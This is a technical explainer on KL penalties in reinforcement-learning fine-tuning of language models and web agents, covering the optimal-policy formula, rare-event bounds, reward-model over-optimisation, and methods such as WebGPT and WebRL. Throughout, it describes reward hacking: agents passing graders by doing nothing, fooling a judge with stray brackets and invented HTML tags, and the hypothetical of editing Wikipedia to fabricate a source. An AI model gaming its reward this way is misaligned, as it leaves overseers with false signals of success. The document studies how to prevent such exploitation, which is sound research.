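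Suppose a shopping agent scores 0.8 when it searches sensibly, because it usually misses one requirement in five, and 1.0 when it buys from a page that a seller has stuffed with keywords. With β at 0.1, the ratio shifts towards buying from the stuffed page by a factor of e², about 7.4. With β at 0.01, it shifts by a factor of e²⁰, about 5 × 10⁸.

If the reference took the ordinary route a million times for each time it took the odd one, then at β = 0.1 the agent would take the odd route about 7 times for every million ordinary ones. At β = 0.01 it would take the odd route about 485 times for each ordinary one. The two routes are equally likely when β is 0.2/ln(10⁶), or about 0.014. A tenfold change in β can therefore take a behaviour from almost never to almost always. Because the odds depend exponentially on 1/β, it is hard to choose β by small adjustments.

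He and colleagues draw a different lesson from the formula. When two outputs score the same, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy, so a good output that the reference seldom produces stays rare. They conclude that the penalty is useful only where the proxy reward is wrong, and they apply it to roughly the 10% of outputs whose scores look least trustworthy. They identify these scores by their disagreement with other reward models. Web agents graded only by a pass-or-fail check would need another signal to compare it with.

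### How the divergence adds up over an episode

An agent built on a language model makes a choice at every token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) states that the divergence over a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. This holds because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The website adds nothing to the total because it responds to a click in the same way whichever policy made the click, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two policies' probabilities.

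A tiny divergence per token can therefore add up to a large total. At 0.01 nats, two policies are hard to tell apart at any one step. For example, changing the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to 57% and 43% produces a divergence of about that size. But over 1,500 tokens the total is 15 nats, which is enough for the agent to always do something that the reference does with probability e⁻¹⁵, or about three times in ten million.

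The agent can also copy the reference for almost the whole episode and then concentrate nearly all 15 nats of divergence in one decision, such as whether to confirm a payment. The average would still be 0.01 nats per token, the same as if the divergence were spread evenly, so a developer who monitors only the average can't distinguish an agent with a slightly different writing style from one that makes a single very strange choice.

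The formula for the optimum also extends to many steps, with the action's expected value replacing the reward at each step. This value is the reward the agent can expect from then on, minus the penalties it will incur later. Brown and colleagues build their training method on this version. The change matters for web agents because chance affects their results. If a site times out in one run out of ten, no value of β will give a success rate above 90%. The figure of 99.98% assumed that the agent's choices alone determine the outcome.

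### A limit on rare events

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference policy, the penalty ensures that it remains very unlikely under the trained policy. A short calculation gives the upper limit on this probability, which depends on the KL budget.

Suppose that some event happens in an episode with probability q under the reference and p under the trained policy. Sort all possible episodes into those with the event and those without it. Grouping outcomes together can lower a divergence but never raise it, a standard result that Song and Zhu also use. So the divergence over the whole episode is at least the divergence between the two groupings:

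KL ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

Two simplifications make this easier to use. The part of the right-hand side that contains ln(1 − q) is never negative, so we can drop it. And p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) is never below −ln 2, its value when p is one half. This leaves KL ≥ p · ln(1/q) − ln 2, or

P(event) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

If an event has a reference probability of one in a million and the divergence is 10 nats, the bound is 10.69/13.82, or 0.77. The next table compares this bound with the exact maximum, found by solving the first inequality numerically.

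| KL over the episode (nats) | Bound on a one-in-a-million event | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41.2% | 41.1% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 76.3% |
| 15 | no limit | 100% |

The simplifications change the bound little at 10 nats. Some policy within 10 nats of the reference does cause the event in three episodes out of four. At small divergences the bound is too pessimistic, and the exact inequality is more useful. By that inequality, guaranteeing that the event's probability stays below 1% requires limiting the divergence to about 0.08 nats for the whole episode, or roughly 0.00005 nats per token over 1,500 tokens.

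Most developers set β instead of limiting the divergence directly, but β also implies a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's reward can exceed the reference's by at most 1. Its penalised score can therefore match or beat the reference's only if its divergence is at most 1/β. When β is 0.1, this limit is 10 nats, as in the example.

The optimal policy has a stronger guarantee. At β = 0.1 it can multiply an event's probability under the reference by at most about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of at most 2.2%. A policy that has only improved on the reference is subject only to the 77% limit, so it matters whether training gets close to the optimum. At β = 0.01 neither bound protects against a one-in-a-million event.

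All of these limits depend on q, the probability that the reference assigns to the event. A reference that only imitates trusted people may be more likely to take a bad action than those people are.

### Would another measure protect better?

Exchanging the two policies in the penalty gives a different optimum. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it for the reference-to-policy KL:

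π(a) = β · π_ref(a) / (λ − r(a))

where λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. There is no exponential here. As β becomes small, the probability of a lower-scoring action falls only in proportion to β.

The reference-to-policy KL is much worse at limiting rare actions, though. Suppose that one action has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. With β at 0.1, the standard penalty limits that action's probability to 2.2%, while the reference-to-policy KL lets it rise to about 90%. The result would be almost the same if the reference probability were one in a billion, because this penalty depends on how much of the reference's behaviour the policy drops, whatever replaces it.

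Cohen and colleagues make a similar case against total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, the trained policy could do something in one episode out of ten that the reference never does. The policy-to-reference KL at least penalizes an action more the rarer it is under the reference.

### How close training gets to the optimum

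*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves a simple relation between a policy's score and its distance from the optimum:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*)

A small β therefore makes it hard to tell policies apart by their scores. In the customer-service example, an agent that always does nothing passes every time, and it is about 3 nats from the optimum, which does nothing in 5% of attempts. The agent's score is 0.3 below the optimum's when β is 0.1, but only 0.03 below when β is 0.01, a difference that might easily get lost in training noise.

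Song and Zhu measured the distance in two small tasks. One agent picked which of eight safety tests to run next, and the other picked the next of 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. With so few options, they could sample each choice 4,096 times and compare the probabilities with the formula. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for eight rounds with β at 0.375, and made the current policy the new reference after each round. If training reached the optimum every time, the multipliers from successive rounds would multiply together, so eight rounds would produce the same policy as one round with β at 0.375/8.

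The formula predicted the pattern of change fairly well. The correlation between predicted and measured changes in probability was 0.76 for the first task and 0.89 for the second. But the policies moved less than predicted, as though β were 3.04 times its real value in one task and 3.45 times in the other. In further runs on the first task, this multiple was close to 1 when β was 1.5 or more. Song and Zhu attribute the gap at smaller values of β to the limited number of training steps and samples.

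Stopping short erred on the side of caution here, because it left the agent closer to its reference policy. If a factor of three applied to the pass-or-fail example, the agent would succeed about 87% of the time instead of 99.98%, and a higher-scoring odd route would also gain less probability. But this protection is accidental, and a developer may lose it by training for longer.

Training can also end at a policy that the formula doesn't predict for any β. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a problem in which the reference gives the best response at least one time in six. Gradient training raises the average reward at every step, yet it first drives the probability of the best response to almost nothing. Progress then nearly stops, and the number of steps needed to come within ε of the highest reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. Ignoring constants, that is about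 3,000 steps for an ε of 1/64 and about 500 million for an ε of 1/400. The theorem holds with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength, because the penalty pulls back strongly only after most of that probability is lost. The problem is a designed worst case, so it doesn't show how often real training stalls in this way.

Sometimes the model can't represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a toy model that writes three-token sequences and passes if the first token matches the last. The model chooses its last token without access to the first, so it can't copy the reference's mixture of the nine valid sequences. With β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on one of them instead of preserving their shares. A web agent that collapsed in the same way could settle on an odd route as easily as on an ordinary one if the grader scored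 them equally and the odd one were easier to learn.

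## What does the penalty do in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. The reward comes from a second model trained to predict those judgements. Its predictions are reliable mainly for the kind of text it was trained on, and the penalty is meant to keep the language model producing that kind of text.

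### From comparisons to a reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate summaries that the posters themselves had written. This supervised model later served as the reference policy. People then picked the better of two summaries of the same post, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

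The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with an extra output layer that produces a single score r. For each comparison, training minimises

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If one summary scores 1 point higher than another, the model is predicting that people would prefer it 73% of the time. For 2 points the figure is 88%. Only differences matter, so the team shifted all the scores to give the human-written summaries an average of zero.

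In the last stage, PPO trains the policy, with each token as an action. A summary y of a post x earns

R = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The score r arrives after the last token, while the penalty applies to every token. For example, suppose a 30-token summary scores 2 points and its log-ratios average 0.5 nats per token, for a total of 15 nats. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.75 and the net reward is 1.25. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 3 and the net reward is −1, which is lower than the reward for an average human-written summary with no divergence.

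Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Part of the improvement came from the models trained this way writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference scores by about 5 points.

### Where the reward model can be trusted

A year earlier, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had adopted the penalty from the dialogue experiments of Jaques and colleagues. They collected their first comparisons on text from the starting model. As training changes the policy, its text looks less and less like the text in those comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate. It will score some text too highly, and training will favour that text.

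A riddle from a later study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton shows how this can happen. They asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small reward model to choose the best of n answers. A much larger reward model supplied the true score. With n at 10, the winner was "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. With n at 100, the winner was a tornado full of sharp debris. The small model scored it at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its true score was −0.34. (A single question is noisy, and at n = 30,000 a pothole won with a true score of 0.55.)

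Ziegler and colleagues also wanted the penalty to keep the outputs varied. In their style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and labellers judged only whether the continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

Another way to deal with unfamiliar text is to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on the original comparisons 71% of the time. For the style tasks, the retraining made no clear difference.

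Neither remedy helps when the labels are poor. The 2019 summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and labellers preferred the results even to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers closely, until the labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

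### A controller for β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β as training went on:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

One of their sentiment experiments had a target KL divergence of 8 nats. If the divergence is 12 nats, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2, and the penalty coefficient β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates. At 7.2 nats, β falls by 1%.

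The controller turns the penalty into a KL budget. A budget of eight nats over a 24-token continuation is a third of a nat per token, which is enough for the policy to always do something that the reference does once in 3,000 attempts. The controller also pushes the policy to use the whole budget. When there is little reward to gain, a fixed β leaves the policy near the reference, but the controller keeps lowering β until even small differences in score move the policy to the target. That seems unwise if those differences are mostly error. Lambert reports that practitioners later went back to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models use no KL penalty.

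OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) applied the same pipeline to a broad range of written instructions. Besides the penalty, its training objective included a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Lambert says this term was meant to repair losses on public language benchmarks. The penalty alone would plausibly not prevent such losses, because dropping a rare skill raises the penalty only slightly and training applies it only to the training prompts. The extra term uses existing text, so the model loses reward if it gets worse at predicting that text, even when it no longer writes anything similar.

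### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is hard to detect during training. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. The answers may become verbose and confident without being more helpful, or repeat rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly. Finding the point where quality peaks would take a large number of human judgements.

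Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a model in place of humans. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and its scores counted as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used a KL penalty in only one set of runs.

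They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. For both methods the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

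Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. The paper writes them as α and β, but b is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still predicted the scores well.

Each formula peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The next table lists consequences of these peaks that don't depend on a and b.

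| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Reinforcement learning: share of the peak gain | Best-of-n: share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 85% | 75% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | below zero |

It is safer to stop too early than too late. A reinforcement learning run that stops at a quarter of the best KL keeps 85% of the possible gain, while one that stops at four times the best KL keeps 61%. The 85% figure is less certain, because Gao and colleagues say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting point.

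How far a policy can safely move from the reference policy seems to depend mostly on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to text outside the reward model's training distribution. They point out that if the reward model's errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly.

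Their formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh comparisons would raise the gold score. If developers retrain the reward model in k rounds, the gold score at distance d rises by b · d · ln k. At the distance where a single round would peak, the gold score is b · d, so four rounds would multiply it by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the team did not test. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use the curves to determine how much divergence a given dataset will support.

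Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it implicitly contains the same reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods of this kind.

### Is the penalty just early stopping?

In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient. A larger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They concluded that the penalty acted much like early stopping, because a developer could have reached the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment.

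At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between the two grew. The formula for the optimum gives reason to expect the higher proxy score, since no other policy with the same divergence as the optimal one earns more expected reward.

The team held this result less firmly than their others. In replies under leogao's online post about the paper, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, they explained that the claim rests on overlapping gold-score curves. The pattern reappeared in other environments, but not with some other training settings. Runs with a stronger penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL, and the team guessed that the gap between the scores may be wider because the extra steps give the policy more chance to exploit the reward model.

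Another reason for caution is that the runs without a penalty still had PPO's clipping, which slows the growth of the divergence, so both policies were restrained. The gold score is also an average, but rare outputs matter most for a guard against degenerate actions. The proxy scores differed at the same KL, so the penalised and unpenalised policies must have been producing different outputs, and one of them could have produced rare nonsense more often without much effect on the average.

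Even if the finding holds, the penalty has a practical use. To stop early, a developer has to know when to stop, and a real project has no gold model to check against. A penalised run settles at some divergence without being stopped. The developer still has to choose β, but a run that goes on too long does less damage.

### Pessimistic reward models

If the problem is that the reward model gives scores that are too high, one could correct the reward model instead of constraining the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage between training the reward model and training the policy. For each post, the supervised model writes 64 summaries, and the one that the current reward model scores highest is selected. Training then lowers that summary's score relative to the score of a summary from the reference policy, while still requiring the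 reward model to fit the human comparisons. This should reduce high scores that the comparisons don't support.

The team tested this on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. The win rate is how often a larger language model rated the policy's summary above the human-written one.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
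| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, removing the penalty ruined the policy. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because stopping the unpenalised run earlier might have prevented the damage. With the pessimistic reward model, the policy did better without the penalty, even at 114 nats from the reference, so a large divergence evidently doesn't always mean bad text.

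The advantage over the usual method is small, though. Over two random seeds, the pessimistic reward without a penalty averaged 41.4%, and the ordinary reward with a penalty averaged 40.5%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the pessimistic version 57% of the time. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic version scored 96.1, with a good deal of variation between seeds, and the ordinary version scored 92.0. Xu and colleagues list only one penalty strength for PPO, so a better-tuned penalty might do as well as the pessimistic reward. They also used small models and a fixed set of comparisons, and no human judges evaluated the final results.

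It is also unclear why the reward model remained reliable so far from the reference. Choosing the best of 64 samples moves at most about 3.2 nats from the policy that generated them, so the extra training stage never searched anywhere near 114 nats. The paper's theorem applies to policies that choose among samples this way, provided the comparisons cover them well, but not to the policy that PPO produced. The method also still uses a reference policy, since the reward model is trained to be pessimistic relative to one.

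### Gradient regularisation

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and steers training toward policies whose reward stays high when their parameters change slightly. The reward is more likely to be accurate for such policies. Suppose two answers mean nearly the same thing, but one scores far higher because of odd formatting. The reward model is probably wrong about at least one of them, and a policy that depends on the formatting would lose much of its reward if its parameters changed slightly.

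Their method subtracts a penalty on the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes as the parameters change:

E[reward] − γ · ‖gradient‖²

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty, which does not use a reference policy. In practice, each update computes the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one experiment, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

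The team compared methods on general instructions, using a language model to label the comparisons and judge the results. They tuned each method's strength and stopped every run early, according to its win rate during training.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
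| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation performed best at every size. The table also bears on Gao and colleagues' finding. If the penalty did no more than early stopping, the runs without regularisation should have matched the penalised ones, but they fell short by 4 to 9 points. Some of that gap may come from tuning, since the penalised runs had several settings to choose from. The training methods also differed. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. Still, this is fair evidence that the penalty can improve the result as well as limit the damage.

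Reference resets, which replace the reference with the current policy at intervals, gave mixed results here but did well on Reddit summaries, where they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Like Song and Zhu's moving reference, the resets should in theory have been equivalent to a single weaker penalty, but no weaker penalty matched them. The team thinks this is because training for longer between resets moves the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate.

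The clearest case of exploitation came from school maths problems with a small language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but a policy still learned to fool it with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. Without regularisation, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the KL penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with gradient regularisation to 67.8%. When a simple rule checked the answers instead, the penalty lowered accuracy. A 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 44.2% with the penalty, 52.1% without it, and 56.2% with gradient regularisation. Neither coefficient was tuned for the maths tasks, so a different β might have done better.

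All of these models were small, and the theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses between discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward can be wrong even where it is flat. They did not encounter such a case, but web agents might. If a grader passes an agent that does nothing, small changes to the agent's parameters will usually leave it doing nothing and still passing. The gradient there is close to zero, so gradient regularisation would not move the agent away from doing nothing.

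## How is the penalty used to train web agents?

Web agents usually learn in the same stages as the summarisers in the previous section, with an imitation policy as the reference. But a web agent's episode contains many commands, and the policy does not control how the websites respond.

### WebGPT and its cloned browsing policy

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model reads a written summary of the current page and issues one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser ignores any text that isn't a valid command, but that text still uses up one of the model's allowed steps. When browsing ends, the model writes an answer that cites the passages it quoted.

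WebGPT first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser, because GPT-3 could not produce correctly formatted commands. The resulting cloned policy was the reference. WebGPT then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. PPO maximised the reward model's score minus a per-token KL penalty for diverging from the cloned policy, with a coefficient of 0.02.

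The team also gave each run a KL budget, summed over the whole episode. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, they compared a couple of budgets using human judgements and stopped training at about 12 nats. At a coefficient of 0.02, 12 nats subtract only 0.24 points of reward. People should prefer an answer with a lead of that size 56% of the time. The penalty was therefore mild, and stopping training did much to limit the divergence.

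People preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the cloned policy's 58% of the time. Best-of-64 sampling from the cloned policy did better, at 68%, even though it diverges from that policy by at most 3.2 nats, about a quarter as much as the reinforcement-learning model does.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sixty-four attempts use more computation and let the agent visit many more websites, then judge afterwards which visits were useful. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from cloned and best-of-n policies, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Combining the two methods added little benefit, and the team left reinforcement learning out of its main models.

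They also describe a degenerate action that the penalty might not have stopped. An agent that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Even if no demonstrator had done this, they expected reinforcement learning to encourage it once the agent happened to try it. If the cloned policy did it once in a million episodes, doing it every time would add 13.8 nats of KL divergence and lower the reward by only 0.28 points. The team relied instead on the list of commands, which let the agent search and follow links but not submit forms.

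### WebRL's objective

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave its agent a wider range of actions, including typing into forms and choosing from menus. The agent was trained on WebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of websites such as a forum, a shop and a map. After imitating demonstrations, it went through eight phases of reinforcement learning. In each phase, a language model generated new tasks resembling those the agent had failed, and filters kept 500 that looked feasible and neither too easy nor too hard. A trained reward model then classified each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward was a proxy, since these classifications were correct only about 80% of the time.

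Learning new tasks can make an agent forget old ones. To limit this, Qi and colleagues penalise departures from the policy that the previous phase produced. In each phase they maximise the expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of

r + β · ln π_ref(a|s)

plus β times the entropy of the trained policy. This is the usual objective of reward minus β times the policy-to-reference KL, with the KL split into two parts as in Sequence Tutor.

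The optimal policy π* satisfies

β · ln[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = A(s, a)

where A is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent can expect on average from that page. WebRL trains the policy to satisfy this equation by minimising the squared difference between its two sides:

loss = (β · ln[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] − A(s, a))²

The advantage therefore sets a target for the log-ratio. If β is 0.5 and an action has an advantage of 0.5, the target is 1, and training should make the action e (about 2.7) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. An action with an advantage of −0.5 should become about 2.7 times less likely than under the reference policy.

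Each update changes the log-probability of an action in proportion to

2β · (A − β · ln[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)])

The table gives the value of the bracket when β is 0.5 and the reference takes the action 10% of the time. A positive number raises the action's probability and a negative number lowers it.

| Current probability | Good action (A = 0.5) | Bad action (A = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +1.30 | +0.30 |
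| 0.10 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.40 | −0.19 | −1.19 |

The penalty gives an extra upward push to a good action whose probability has fallen below its reference probability. Once training raises the probability past its target of 27%, the update lowers it again, even though the action is good. A bad action that has become too common gets a strong downward push, but if its probability has fallen below its target of 3.7%, the update raises it again. The penalty thus preserves actions that the reference took, including bad ones.

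The true advantage is unknown in practice, so WebRL trains a second network to predict the chance of success from each page. It estimates the advantage as the average of two quantities, the change in the predicted chance after the action and the difference between the final result and the prediction before the action. The network's predictions leave out the penalties that the agent will incur later, so the loss only approximates the penalised objective.

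The squared loss can learn from old episodes, whereas PPO needs fresh ones, which are slow to collect on websites. It can also lower the probability of a bad action. Qi and colleagues considered a form of weighted imitation that weights each action by exp(A/β), which is always positive, so training still encourages bad actions to some degree. The squared loss did better in their comparison, but it also had replayed episodes to learn from, and weighted imitation did not.

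### What WebRL achieved, and what its ablations test

The test set, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks. The table gives the share that each model completed.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After WebRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-4, 9 billion | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |

For the smaller Llama model, imitation contributed about 16 points of the gain and reinforcement learning about 22. The best competing method, DigiRL, reached 30.3%, but it trained on a fixed set of tasks. When Qi and colleagues added their changing curriculum to DigiRL, it improved significantly but still scored lower than WebRL.

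WebRL also keeps a replay buffer of successful episodes from earlier phases. It reuses only actions to which the current policy assigns an average probability per token between 0.5 and 0.95, which excludes both very likely and very unlikely actions. In a first-phase test, this filter gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% when the agent reused all actions and 23.0% when it reused only the least likely ones. Like the penalty, the filter steers updates away from behaviour that is unlikely under the policy.

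Qi and colleagues tested WebRL with parts of the method removed. Throughout training, the full method did better than a version without the KL penalty. Without the replay buffer, both versions got worse over time, but the one with the penalty declined more slowly, while the one without it fell below its starting level.

However, the version without the penalty also replaces the squared loss with REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm that changes an action's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. Deleting the log-ratio from WebRL's update leaves the REINFORCE update multiplied by 2β. But REINFORCE is meant for data from the current policy, and one of the unpenalised versions still trained on old episodes from the buffer, which may explain some of its deficit. Comparing the two versions without a buffer is fairer and suggests that the penalty slows forgetting, although the size of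 their updates may still differ. A cleaner test would keep the squared loss and vary only β.

Qi and colleagues ran a test of this kind within a single phase. At β = 0.01 the agent did badly with or without the replay buffer, and the formula suggests why. An advantage of 0.5 sets a target log-ratio of 50, but if the reference already takes the action 10% of the time, the log-ratio can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. Training therefore keeps pushing the action's probability towards 1, and the agent overfits the latest episodes.

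Without the buffer, performance rose and then fell as β increased, and values of 1 or more restricted the agent too much. At β = 1, even an advantage of 1 makes an action only 2.7 times as likely. With the buffer, performance stayed high at larger values of β, which Qi and colleagues attribute to more frequent and more varied updates.

The test covered only one phase, so it can't show how β affects drift over eight phases. β also multiplies the whole update, so changing it may change the speed of learning as well as the strength of the penalty. The published settings for the main runs don't include β, so it is unclear how close their β was to the best value.

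### An anchor that preserves a bad habit

Agents trained only by imitation tended to repeat actions. On tasks that required analysing a table in the shop's management system, they issued "Scroll Down" so often that they got stuck in loops. WebRL's agent got stuck much less. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the network that predicts success, because scrolling without progress doesn't make success more likely.

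The reward corrected this habit even though the penalty discouraged the change. In the first phase, the reference was the imitation policy, so the agent incurred a penalty for scrolling less. In Sequence Tutor, the music rules likewise corrected the frozen network's habit of repeating notes, despite a similar penalty.

Suppose that on one page the reference policy scrolls nine times for every click, and that clicking raises the chance of success by 0.5 compared with scrolling. With the penalty weight β at 0.5, the optimal policy divides the odds of scrolling by e, from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, so it still scrolls 77% of the time. If the reference policy stayed fixed, longer training would not improve on this.

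WebRL replaces its reference policy after every phase. If each phase reached its optimum and the advantage of clicking stayed the same, the odds of scrolling rather than clicking would fall by the same factor eight times. By the end, the agent would click about 331 times for every scroll.

The same arithmetic can make a rare exploit common. Suppose the first reference uses a trick that fools the reward model once for every 10,000 ordinary attempts, and the trick raises the reward by the same 0.5. A fixed reference would let the trick become 2.7 times as common. After eight changes of reference, the agent would use it in 23% of attempts. The largest step between phases would be only 0.07 nats, but the final policy would be 1.6 nats from the first reference. WebRL's penalty discourages a large change within a phase but does not limit the total drift from the imitation policy.

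### Fixed, reset and averaged references

A fixed reference is the best choice if its behaviour is trustworthy, but it also keeps the agent close to the reference's mistakes. Resetting the reference periodically lets the agent move away from these mistakes, but also lets new ones accumulate. At the extreme, the reference is the policy that collected the latest batch, as in the baseline of *Target Policy Optimization*, where the penalty only stabilises training.

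An intermediate choice is a reference that follows the agent slowly. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use an exponential moving average of the neural network's parameters:

new reference = η · old reference + (1 − η) · current policy

The recommended settings are η = 0.99 and an update every 10 training steps. With these, the starting model's share of the average halves about every 690 steps, so it would still be about 60% after 500 steps. In a short run, this reference stays close to a fixed one.

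Their analysis of training also shows what kind of restraint a moving average provides. Let α be the learning rate, g a steady push from the reward, and λ a measure of how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour. From their equations, once the gap between policy and reference has settled, each training step moves the policy by

α · g · (1 − η) / (1 − η + α · β · λ)

With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the policy eventually stops at some distance from the reference. With η below 1, the policy keeps moving as long as moving further increases the reward. If αβλ is 0.01 and η is 0.99, it moves at half the speed it would without a penalty. So a moving-average reference limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far. A stronger penalty isn't always safer because, according to the equations, training becomes unstable when αβλ exceeds 1 + η.

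Zhang and Ba tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine. When trained with ordinary GRPO, the model answered an average of 31.2% of questions correctly across seven question sets. Replacing the fixed reference with a moving average raised this to 34.8%. These figures don't show whether the agent's searches became more or less sensible.

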